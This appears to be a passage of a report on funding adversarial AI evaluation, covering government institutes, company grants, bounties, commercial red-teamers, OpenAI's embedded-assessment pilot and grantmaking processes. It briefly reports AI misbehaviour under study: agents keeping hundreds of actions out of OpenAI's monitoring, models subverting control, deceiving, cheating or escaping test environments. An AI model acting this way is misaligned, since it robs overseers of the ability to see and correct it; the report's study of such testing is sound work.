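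The renaming to CAISSI in the autumn apparently changed little about the centre's job. In 2025 NIST described CAISI as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the same description, with "AI" replaced by "SI". The change mainly makes funding harder to trace, because budget documents now have to be searched for three names. The House bill would add a fourth, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. NIST's general web page on AI also has a new title, *Super intelligence* (2017).

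The informal reporting line to the White House could matter more, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Associated Press learned of it from two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear the administration could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

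Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources and needed to attract talented people for temporary service. But an informal reporting line doesn't change how CAISI is funded. Its money still comes through the Commerce Department's appropriation, so Congress would have to agree to any large increase.

### Why the UK-to-US ratios differ

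Comparisons of the two institutes give different results. In July 2026 one reported ratio put Britain's funding at almost six times America's. In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British budget. It didn't show the calculation. The ratio is

R = e·U / A

where U is the British budget in pounds, A is the American budget in dollars, and e is the number of dollars per pound. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, which makes e about 1.34. Using this rate throughout:

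| British figure | American figure | Ratio, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million a year | $10 million, the 2026 ceiling | 9 |
| £66 million a year | $11 million, from NIST's budget office | 8 |
| £60 million, from £240 million over four years | $10 million | 8 |
| £106 million, with the extra £120 million spread over three years | $10 million | 14 |
| £66 million a year | $28 million, the request for 2027 | 3 |

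The Associated Press could therefore have got one-eighth by using the four-year average for Britain, or by rounding generously. The lower ratio from July is harder to explain. If CAISI's budget was $10 million, a ratio just below six implies a British budget of about £44 million, which is lower than any of the annual figures above. Exchange rates can't explain it either, because the pound would have to have been worth about a third less to bring the ratio down from nine to six. Someone may have forgotten to convert the currency, since dividing £66 million by $11 million without converting gives exactly six. Or the calculation may have used a different year or left out some of UK AISI's spending, such as its grants.

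The ratio's rise from almost six to about eight therefore doesn't show that Britain pulled further ahead between July and November, because neither country's annual funding changed enough to explain it. The extra £120 million would have raised the ratio well above eight unless it was spread over many years, and CAISI had not yet received its 2027 appropriation.

Even if the ratio is correct, it compares budgets that cover different work. UK AISI's budget includes alignment research and work on how societies can adapt to AI, while CAISI also develops standards. The ratio for adversarial testing alone could be higher or lower than eight. Calculating it would require both institutes to publish how much they spend on testing, including the staff and computing they borrow from elsewhere in government.

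### Public money outside the institutes

A government may also pay testers from outside an institute's budget. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have a programme called AI Forge, which is funded from different budgets than CAISI and so won't appear in a search for CAISI's funding.

Governments can also buy evaluations through contracts. A grant usually supports a researcher's own proposal, while a contract pays for a result the buyer has specified. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, has put out a tender for technical assistance on AI safety. It divided the work into separate lots, so a specialist in biological risks can bid without expertise in cyber attacks. METR is one of the office's contractors.

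Tender values need the same care as grant announcements. The advertised value is often the most the buyer may spend over the whole contract, and bidders may offer to do the work for less. Members of a large consortium may also share one award. An evaluator's income from a contract is therefore what the buyer pays it, minus whatever it passes on to partners.

The British government may buy more from private testers. HM Treasury announced an extra £60 million for a scheme in which the government pays companies to develop solutions to public problems, including in AI security and assurance (checking that a system works as claimed). techUK put the amount at £80 million after the Budget. The money also covers health and care, so evaluators can expect far less than the full amount.

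A £25 million fund for AI and cyber security, part of the National Cyber Shield, is meant to support British companies working on cyber defence. Like UK AISI's £5 million programme, it has "Challenge Fund" in its official name, but the two are unrelated. A company that sells automated hacking tests might win money from the £25 million fund by showing that the tests help protect ordinary computer systems, even if it never examines a frontier model.

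Neither programme guarantees work for third-party evaluators. The government has a plan to develop a trusted market in independent AI assurance, and techUK is one of its official partners. In its review of the Budget, techUK noted that the plan still had no dedicated funding.

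## Money and access from AI companies, customers and investors

AI companies run most of the evaluations in their own system cards. They also support outside testers, and the form of that support matters as much as the amount. A tester can use a $50,000 contract to pay a salary, but can use $50,000 in credits only to run models, and may earn nothing from pursuing a $50,000 reward. Commercial testers now also raise money from investors who hope that testing will become a large business.

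### Who sets the question and who keeps the result

The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of support, though a particular agreement can differ.

| Kind of support | Who sets the question | Who controls the result | What an outside tester receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Developer | Developer | Nothing directly |
| Paid contract | Developer, after some negotiation | Usually the developer | A fee, often with private access |
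| Free model usage | Tester | Tester, within the terms of use | Credits |
| Research grant | Tester, within subjects the company picks | Usually the tester or a university | Cash, credits or both |
| Pooled fund | The fund's call for proposals, then the applicant | Usually the applicant | Cash |
| Bug bounty | Developer, through its rules on what counts | Usually the developer | A reward for a valid finding |

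Under a contract, the client pays the tester to answer the client's question. In its early days, Apollo Research red-teamed OpenAI's system for customising models before OpenAI released it, and UK AISI hired Apollo to develop tests for deception. The tests are valuable to whoever keeps them after the contract ends. In the worked budget for Heron, task design and human baselines made up $260,000 of the $420,000. A tester that keeps the tasks and baselines can offer the next client a much lower price or make a profit, but the tester has to start again if the client keeps them.

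Credits let testers choose their own research question, but they cover only one item in the budget. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the American company's service for retraining models. The credits are for safety research on models with public weights, and suggested subjects include whether a model's hacking skills help defenders more than attackers. For Heron, $50,000 in credits would be five times the $10,000 it needs for model usage, but would not cover any of the other $410,000 in its budget.

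A bug bounty puts the financial risk on the tester. Someone who has a chance p of winning a reward B after h hours of work earns an average of pB/h per hour. Suppose Heron's developer offers $20,000 for a prompt that defeats its biological filters, and a tester thinks she has a 10% chance of finding one in 100 hours. Her expected pay is $20 an hour, and she will probably get nothing. This is cheap for the developer, but it makes an unclaimed reward hard to interpret. The filters may have withstood hundreds of skilled attackers, or the skilled attackers may have decided that the expected pay was too low to try.

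### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the four companies as supporters, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. It doesn't say how much each gave, so it is unclear how much of the money came from the companies.

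The companies didn't run the fund themselves at first. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes the administrator, Meridian Prime, as independent. Late that year the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and the call Frontier Model Forum lists as its most recent closed in January 2025. In June, after the proposals had come in, the Meridian Institute announced that it was winding down, and the Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over the fund's management.

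The Forum announced the second group of grantees on 11 December 2025, almost a year after the call had closed. (Some may have received their money earlier.) There were 11 of them, from more than 100 proposals, so at most about one applicant in nine succeeded. Going by the project titles that Frontier Model Forum published, six are close to adversarial evaluation:

| Grantee | Subject of the project |
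|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks from agents that operate computers |
| FAR.AI | The gap between safety and adversaries in language models |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark, apparently for industrial control systems, and a human uplift study |
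| Morgan State University | How people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |

FutureHouse, an AI science nonprofit, also got a grant for benchmarks, but they cover the design of experiments and probably involve no adversary. The Forum hasn't broken down the total of more than $5 million. If the grants were equal, the six for work close to adversarial evaluation would come to about $2.7 million, or more than half of the round, compared with 3% of Open Philanthropy's early 2025 list under the narrow rule. A call for proposals that names evaluation can do more for testers than a much larger fund for AI safety in general.

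The second round used about half of the original pledge. The other half comprises the first round, any running costs and the money still unspent. The Forum says it will spend what remains on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund found no new grantees or news from the fund in 2026. The fund seems to be closing, though the Forum hasn't said so.

Spread over the three years since October 2023, even the full $10 million comes to only a little over $3 million a year, about a tenth of what Redwood Research alone now gets from Coefficient.

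Companies still put money into other joint funds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division are among the backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes a joint fund with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA to study the risks when large numbers of agents with different owners interact. The fund offered grants of up to $1 million, and applications closed in August 2026. It covers understanding and controlling those risks as well as evaluating them, so testers can expect only part of the $10 million.

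### NVIDIA's computing and Mercor's experts

NVIDIA will deliver its promised $250 million of computing through its British cloud partners, spread evenly over five years. A share is for three university projects, and most is for the wider British research community in AI safety and security. If an hour on a fast AI chip costs $2.50 (prices vary a lot), $50 million a year buys 20 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips all year.

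It is unclear how much of that will reach testers. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* describes the computing as dedicated to safety testing of AI agents, but the named university projects also do a lot of other work. The Oxford-led lab works on systems that learn and adapt alongside people, the lab at University College London explores new open-source designs for AI, and Imperial College's work includes robotics.

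Chips are also useful mainly for work on models whose weights are public. A researcher can use them to run such a model thousands of times, retrain it to remove its refusals, or train an automated attacker. Researchers still have to pay to use a model that runs on its developer's own systems, and a British group that wanted to test Heron would need permission.

In September 2026 Mercor, a company that finds experts to produce training data for AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research. Mercor's interests, as listed on Manifund, include red-teaming methods, agents that break out of their test environments, and models that notice they are being tested. Researchers can apply at any time. The money can cover their hours, model usage, conferences, and the time of experts from Mercor's platform.

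The experts could be the most useful part of Mercor's support. Human baselines were the largest line in Heron's budget, and people able to attempt a 16-hour task are hard to find, but Mercor already recruits such people as its business. Mercor may provide some of the $5 million by paying people on its own platform, and that part would be more accurately recorded as in-kind support. The full $5 million would pay for about 12 tests like Heron's.

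Applicants for Mercor's award must be in the United States or Britain. The award goes to their institution, which can be a university, a nonprofit research organisation, a public benefit corporation or a small startup. Startups that sell AI training data, and so compete with Mercor, can't apply. Freelance red-teamers can't apply unless they have an institution to receive the award.

### How Irregular and Gray Swan make money

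Commercial testers get money from customers, who pay for work, and from investors, who buy shares they expect to rise in value. In the early years, investment is usually much larger than customer revenue, but a funder can infer less from it about how much testing takes place.

Irregular, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in September 2025. The firm attacks models and also watches them attack simulated targets, for example to see whether a model can get past antivirus software. Irregular (2025) named Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures as the lead investors and listed OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), also lists Google DeepMind as a partner. The $80 million combines two rounds, which CTech reports as $30 million and, a few weeks later, about $50 million.

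At that time Irregular reported "millions" in annual revenue. Even at $9 million a year, the investment would have equalled almost nine years of revenue. Sequoia and the other investors must expect the market for this work to become many times larger than what a handful of AI companies spend on tests before each release.

Gray Swan shows where that growth might come from. The company grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that it raised $40 million in May 2026 and had more than 20 customers. It runs Arena, a continuous public competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models, and has collected over a million records of realistic attacks from it. Gray Swan uses these records to train two products that ordinary companies can buy. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI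 systems, and Cygnal sits in front of those systems and blocks dangerous behaviour.

Besides a fee, testing frontier models therefore gives Gray Swan new attacks to train its products on. It also brings publicity, as 11 recent system cards cite its work, which is good advertising to companies choosing a security supplier. These benefits could make frontier testing cheaper for developers, since they give Gray Swan reasons to accept a low margin. They might also lead it to favour attacks that ordinary companies worry about, such as hidden instructions that make an agent leak customer data, over slower work on whether a model schemes.

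Link says the $40 million will go to selling the products, working more closely with AI developers and expanding the team, so it isn't a budget for evaluations. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* says Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) grew more than tenfold in two quarters. This claim needs care because Madrona co-led the investment and gives no starting figure. The growth could have been from $100,000 to $1 million or from $2 million to $20 million.

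Totals for the whole market are less reliable. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts $207 million in nine deals for evaluation and red-teaming firms between January 2025 and March 2026. But $150 million of that went to LMArena, which mainly ranks models by which answers people prefer, leaving $57 million. The list also omits Irregular's $80 million from the same period, which would more than double the remainder.

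### Apollo's move from grants to investors

Apollo had tried to fund itself through philanthropy. In December 2024, a year and a half after it started, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for funders who would commit at least $1 million a year over the long term, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising. It was also expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft, so the demand from AI companies that it later gave as its reason for becoming a public benefit corporation was real. The shortage of steady grants probably mattered too, although Apollo didn't mention it in its January 2026 announcement of the change.

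The change raised a question of ownership, because donors had paid for research that a private company would now sell. According to Apollo Research, an outside firm valued the intellectual property and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original mission, for example on building up the field of evaluations. Apollo didn't disclose the price, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the deal was fair to the donors.

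Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. The board will have a second such seat if it grows to six. The other directors can outvote the independent ones two to one on the present board and four to two on the larger one, so the independent directors' influence depends on argument and the threat of a public resignation.

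Apollo has not published the size of its seed round, but has said that investors offered more than it wanted to take. One investor was Macroscopic Ventures, which also gives grants, so philanthropic money can reach an evaluator as an investment that a grant database won't show. Coefficient has also begun investing in AI and biosecurity companies, and expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. By default, it and Good Ventures donate their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no stake in companies affected by their AI policy grants. If some of the companies Coefficient invests in are testers, this could become one of the larger sources of money for testers.

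Investors in an evaluation company get their money back when it goes public or is bought, and the most likely buyers include the AI developers whose models it tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings, for more than $5 billion. According to the report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. A sale would have turned Goodfire from an outside tester into an internal OpenAI team, and OpenAI's competitors would have been very unlikely to let that team examine their unreleased models. A funder who supports a commercial evaluator may want to ask what would happen to its public tools and its work for other developers if it were sold.

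### What OpenAI's embedded assessors receive

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just promised embedded evaluators. These promises from two of the largest developers created a new kind of demand for testers.

At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the promise might not mean much if evaluators got too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little effect on decisions.

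OpenAI had already tried a small version in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. The two researchers worked on site, accompanied by staff, using OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. One flaw they found let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

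In November OpenAI announced a larger pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models.

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined job. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. That is 24 person-months of work, about 17 times as much as METR and Redwood did in the summer. At $500,000 per employee per year, the rough assumption used earlier for METR, it would cost about $1 million.

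METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access, and is also due to retest OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Going by that description, Mowshowitz is right that this looks a lot like contract work.

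OpenAI chose all four. It is clearest who pays for METR's work. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its donors are presumably paying for work that OpenAI requested and will benefit from. Apollo and Goodfire are companies with customers, so it would be normal for them to charge a fee. A philanthropist who wants more embedded assessments should therefore check in each case whether a grant would fund an additional assessment or only one the developer would otherwise pay for.

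The publication terms are better than in the summer. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do. Oddly, Apollo can publish a finding based on a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

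The access is much narrower than an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thought that only two of the four could really talk to staff.

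An assessor who can search only where the developer has agreed will struggle to notice problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement, and talking with staff is one of the main ways to learn about them. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He was also one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired before the announcement, and he has since said that Altman overpromised in September and that the company wants to retreat quietly from the promise. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support his view that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

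OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is voluntarily running the pilot with credible partners, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. His assessment seems fair. Four months for six people is far more than the week that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a funder can reasonably treat the pilot as a real increase in access without calling it employee-like.

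### The White House accord and the state bills

OpenAI also says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the assessments support its commitments to the US government under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. Six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

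The accord provides no public money for testers. A company that signed presumably chooses its auditor and negotiates the fee, much as it would for its financial accounts. It could also change auditors or stop the audits without breaking any law, so an evaluator who hired 20 people because of the accord would be taking a considerable risk.

A legal duty to undergo audits would provide steadier funding. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which would give testers a date to plan for and customers who need an audit every year. The audited company usually pays under such laws, so they move the cost of testing from donors and taxpayers to developers.

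California's two bills address the supply of auditors. SB 813, as its sponsors first drafted it, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could then choose among the approved bodies, which would probably depend on developers' fees for their income. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment could make their work more credible to buyers, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to hire them.

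Even a modest legal duty to buy assessments could bring in a large sum by this field's standards. If the accord's six signatories each bought one assessment a year at the scale and price of Apollo's pilot, they would spend about $6 million a year in total. Apollo is covering only one subject, so a full audit that also covered hacking, biological risks and safeguards might cost five times as much. Six of those audits would cost $30 million a year, or about a third of UK AISI's budget.

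Whether testers receive that money depends on what the rules accept as an audit. A consulting firm could read a developer's safety policies and interview a few managers for a small fraction of what it costs to put six researchers inside the company for four months. If the rules accept both and let developers choose, most will buy the cheaper audit.

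## Choosing how to distribute the funds

A funder with $5 million for adversarial testing could give it all to one team or divide it into more than a thousand small grants. Either way, the funder needs a method for finding, judging and paying testers. Five methods are common, and many programmes combine them.

| Method | Steps from proposal to payment |
|---|---|
| Invited grant | The funder's staff choose a subject, approach a team, question it about its plans and budget, agree terms and pay, often in instalments |
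| Open call | The funder publishes a subject and a deadline, applicants send proposals, staff screen them, reviewers rank the rest, and the funder signs agreements and pays |
| Regranting | A donor gives someone a budget, that person picks a project, and a host organisation makes legal checks and pays |
| Contract | The buyer describes the work, testers bid or negotiate, both sides sign, the tester delivers and the buyer pays |
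| Prize | The sponsor publishes rules, competitors do the work at their own expense, judges check the results and the sponsor pays the winners |

### Invited grants and open calls

Most philanthropic money for AI safety is given by invitation. Only six of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most of the proposals it receives. Coefficient Giving had some open calls in November, but they were for training, events and similar work, so a tester's best route to funding there was probably its programme for founders of new organisations.

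Invitations suit large, long commitments because grantmakers can spend weeks learning how a team works and suggest a more ambitious plan than the team had in mind. But they can invite only people they have heard of. Teams that nobody considered aren't recorded as rejections, so it is very hard to tell how often this method misses good testers.

Open calls can reach people the funder doesn't know. They work best when the funder can define the question but isn't sure who could answer it, as with the Frontier Model Forum's call on evaluating AI agents. AI Forge, the American government programme for university research, is another example, with abstracts due by 6 November 2026 and one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

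The usual problem with open calls is delay. The Forum announced its grantees almost a year after its call closed, and Schmidt Sciences missed its summer dates for two decisions in 2026. By the time a tester gets the money, the model named in the proposal may be two versions old. A call should therefore ask for a method that applicants can use on whatever model is current when they start.

### Regranting and contracts

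Regranting is faster because one person can decide alone. About 167 projects received $7.05 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, an average of about $42,000 each. Some of that money came from ordinary donors. One of Manifund's regrantors, the trader Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 programme called the Falcon Fund, which mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in about a week.

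The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a larger version, in which about 40 "Speculators" can each approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000 in fast "Speculation Grants". Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme started. The fund says most recipients get their money within a month of approval.

Regrantors may favour their friends, or fund a weak idea because nobody else looked at it. Comparing their grants with the recommendations of a slower process gives some idea of how much they overfund. In the fund's 2025 round, about 9% of the money already given out as Speculation Grants was in excess of what the full round later recommended for the same groups. That is fairly low, though the later judges may have been reluctant to contradict a grant already made.

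Lightcone Commons, the new grant platform that Tallinn and Moskovitz support, gives its regrantors a reason to be careful. They can pay a project immediately, but are reimbursed only from what the next full round allocates to that project. A regrantor who keeps backing projects that others reject will run out of budget.

Contracts suit work that the buyer can describe in advance, such as testing one model on certain tasks and reporting by a certain date. They fail when the description is wrong. For example, if the contract sets too low a token limit, the tester can meet every requirement and still make the model look much less capable than it is. Paying for each vulnerability found doesn't solve this, because it rewards testers for reporting twenty shallow problems instead of spending a month on a serious one.

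### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes most of its money through the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". It starts like an open call, but the people who judge the applications, called recommenders, don't vote or agree on a ranking. There were twelve recommenders in 2026.

An applicant fills in one form, which also requests a Speculation Grant. Receiving that grant guarantees the application a place in the next round. For each application they evaluate, the recommenders draw a curve showing how much good each extra dollar would do. The curve normally falls, because a team's first $100,000 may pay for its most important researcher and its tenth $100,000 for a nicer office. The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves.

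The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of letting each one direct more money. Software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of delegating the budget and calculates an amount for each applicant. The funder can adjust these amounts before the fund announces them. Payment follows the announcement, and the fund says a whole round takes six to eight months.

A simplified example has two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and $600,000 to give away. They score each block of $100,000 from 0 to 10:

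| Applicant | Recommender | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-testing team | Ana | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent-testing team | Ben | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Biology trial | Ana | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Biology trial | Ben | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| New attack idea | Ana | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New attack idea | Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, so each directs $300,000. They take turns placing a $100,000 block where they think it would do the most good, given what the other has already funded. Ana starts with the testing team, which she scores at 10, and Ben starts with the biology trial, which he scores at 9. Ana gives the team a second block (8), and Ben does the same for the trial (8). Ana then gives her last block to the attack idea (7) because she scores a third block for the team lower (6), and Ben gives his last block to the trial (7). The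 team ends up with $200,000, the trial with $300,000 and the attack idea with $100,000.

Averaging their scores would have left the attack idea with nothing, because the six blocks with the highest averages are three for the team and three for the trial. The S-process lets a single enthusiast fund an unusual project, which seems valuable in a field where new attacks often look unpromising to most people.

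The funder's trust in each recommender also matters a lot. If Ben directs $400,000 and Ana only $200,000, the trial gets $400,000 and the attack idea gets nothing, even though neither has changed their mind about the idea. An applicant could lose a grant this way without finding out why.

A badly drawn curve can also change where money goes. Suppose the two have equal budgets again, but Ben accidentally assigns no value to funding the trial beyond $200,000. His last block then goes to the testing team, leaving the trial with two thirds of its money.

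The fund also uses an average, adding a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that combines all the recommenders' curves and gives each person equal influence. In the 2025 round, it supplied $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund figures. Many recommenders probably liked FAR.AI without making it a top priority. The fund divides recommenders into three groups, and SecureBio got all of its $754,000 from those in the main track.

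After the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran the simulation again with a larger budget and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*. A donor who wants to support testing but has no staff could start from such a list, at least while the information is current.

### The 2026 round and its problems

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, an average of about $549,000. It had expected $14 million to $28 million. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the fund's later results show that every completed round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded its estimate, so these estimates aren't upper limits.

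The split between tracks was even further from what the fund expected. It had set aside $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, which is meant to look for ways to avoid concentrated power. The track's three recommenders directed $31.22 million, compared with $13.49 million for the six in the main track, presumably because the funders gave the Freedom Track recommenders far more weight. Recommenders in any track can support any application in the main round, so a tester can benefit from the Freedom Track without proposing a project about freedom. METR's largest share in 2025, $265,000 of its $548,000, came from that track.

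Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, acknowledged in September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays. The company also declined to process some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. It says it doesn't want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

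The company set up a panel of nine outside organisations for disputed cases and asked for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It first said the panel could approve or veto grants, but later corrected this to say that the panel only advises. Only four of the nine are named. One is FAR.AI, which receives money from the fund and may also advise it on other applicants.

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, written before the results came out, one of the 2026 recommenders describes the work. The company told recommenders to expect 30 hours, but the required tasks took much longer. In one task, recommenders had an hour to glance at some 150 to 200 applications and score each for interest, or about 20 seconds per application. The recommender thinks he read none of them in full, partly because they were so long. A colleague's curves initially gave zero value to any money beyond $1.7 million per applicant,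 and the colleague changed some of them after he objected. Another recommender, who may be that colleague, replied that the limit made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism as a whole.

Ashkie disputed parts of this, writing that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide up the rest. He admitted that the software wasn't consistently good enough, and found four cases in which it had cut or reversed the recommender's notes. Both accounts are compatible with people having too little time. If twelve recommenders had each worked 30 hours, they would have directed about $175,000 per person-hour. Even at 90 hours each, the figure would be about $58,000.

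The critic still thought the fund's decisions were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better process could with the same budget. He also liked the basic idea, because donors can use several people's judgement without giving any one of them all the power. Lightcone Commons uses a redesigned version of the process and hopes to run a round every month. It expected its first round to distribute about $45 million but had published no results by 1 November, so it is too early to tell whether the redesign works better.

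### What acceptance rates and speed show

Smaller programmes work very differently. grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million in July 2026. It funded 33 of 581 applications (5.7%), with an average grant of $30,303. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, individuals could apply without a legal entity, and one reviewer was specifically looking for evaluations. The organisers aimed to finish about two weeks after the priority deadline.

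BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by 1 November, an average of about $7,200 across two programmes. The 1,181 rapid grants averaged about $3,000, while the 95 grants for people changing careers averaged about $59,500. By late November, BlueDot Impact's *Grants* listed about $11.9 million across 1,473 grants, partly because the total now included its programme for new organisations.

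It is tempting to conclude that grantmaking.ai was choosy and BlueDot careless, but these figures can't show that. If a programme spends its whole budget B on grants that average g, and n people apply, the acceptance rate is

a = B / (g·n)

This formula doesn't include the quality of the applications. An easier form or a popular blog post about the programme could double n and halve the acceptance rate without improving the grants.

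The success rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. At grantmaking.ai, staff screened out 143 applications and reviewers endorsed 91. The 33 funded projects were 7.5% of the applications that passed screening and, if reviewers endorsed all 33, 36% of those endorsed. Funding the other 58 endorsed applications at the same average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million, so a shortage of money seems to explain many of the rejections.

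Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had a 54% acceptance rate, excluding applications that staff had rejected immediately. Dividing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 115 grants in 2026 by the roughly 200 proposals that reached its recommenders gives a similar rate of about 57%, but almost all of those proposals had already passed an earlier check by a Speculator.

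Rejection is weak evidence about an individual project too. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grant programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down many good ideas because the organisers couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, had conflicts of interest or ran out of money. A funder should ask why another programme rejected a tester before drawing any conclusion from the rejection.

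Speed is also hard to interpret. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* describes a form that takes about 15 minutes and an average wait of five days for a decision. A successful applicant then submits a claim, BlueDot makes any required checks and pays a lump sum, and the recipient sends a short report within 60 days of finishing.

Five days may be enough for a $3,000 grant. Suppose another day of checking costs $400 in staff time and raises the chance of spending the money well by ten percentage points. The extra day is worth it only if the grant is larger than $4,000. On the same assumptions, a $549,000 grant would justify many such checks, although a five-month wait doesn't mean anyone spent five months checking.

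A better way to judge quality is to look at the results. Because grantmaking.ai requires quarterly public updates, outsiders will be able to see which projects produced a usable test. Ideally, a funder would also follow up with a random sample of rejected applicants. If they did work as good as the grantees' with money from other funders, the selection process probably added little.

### Prizes for attacks and benchmarks

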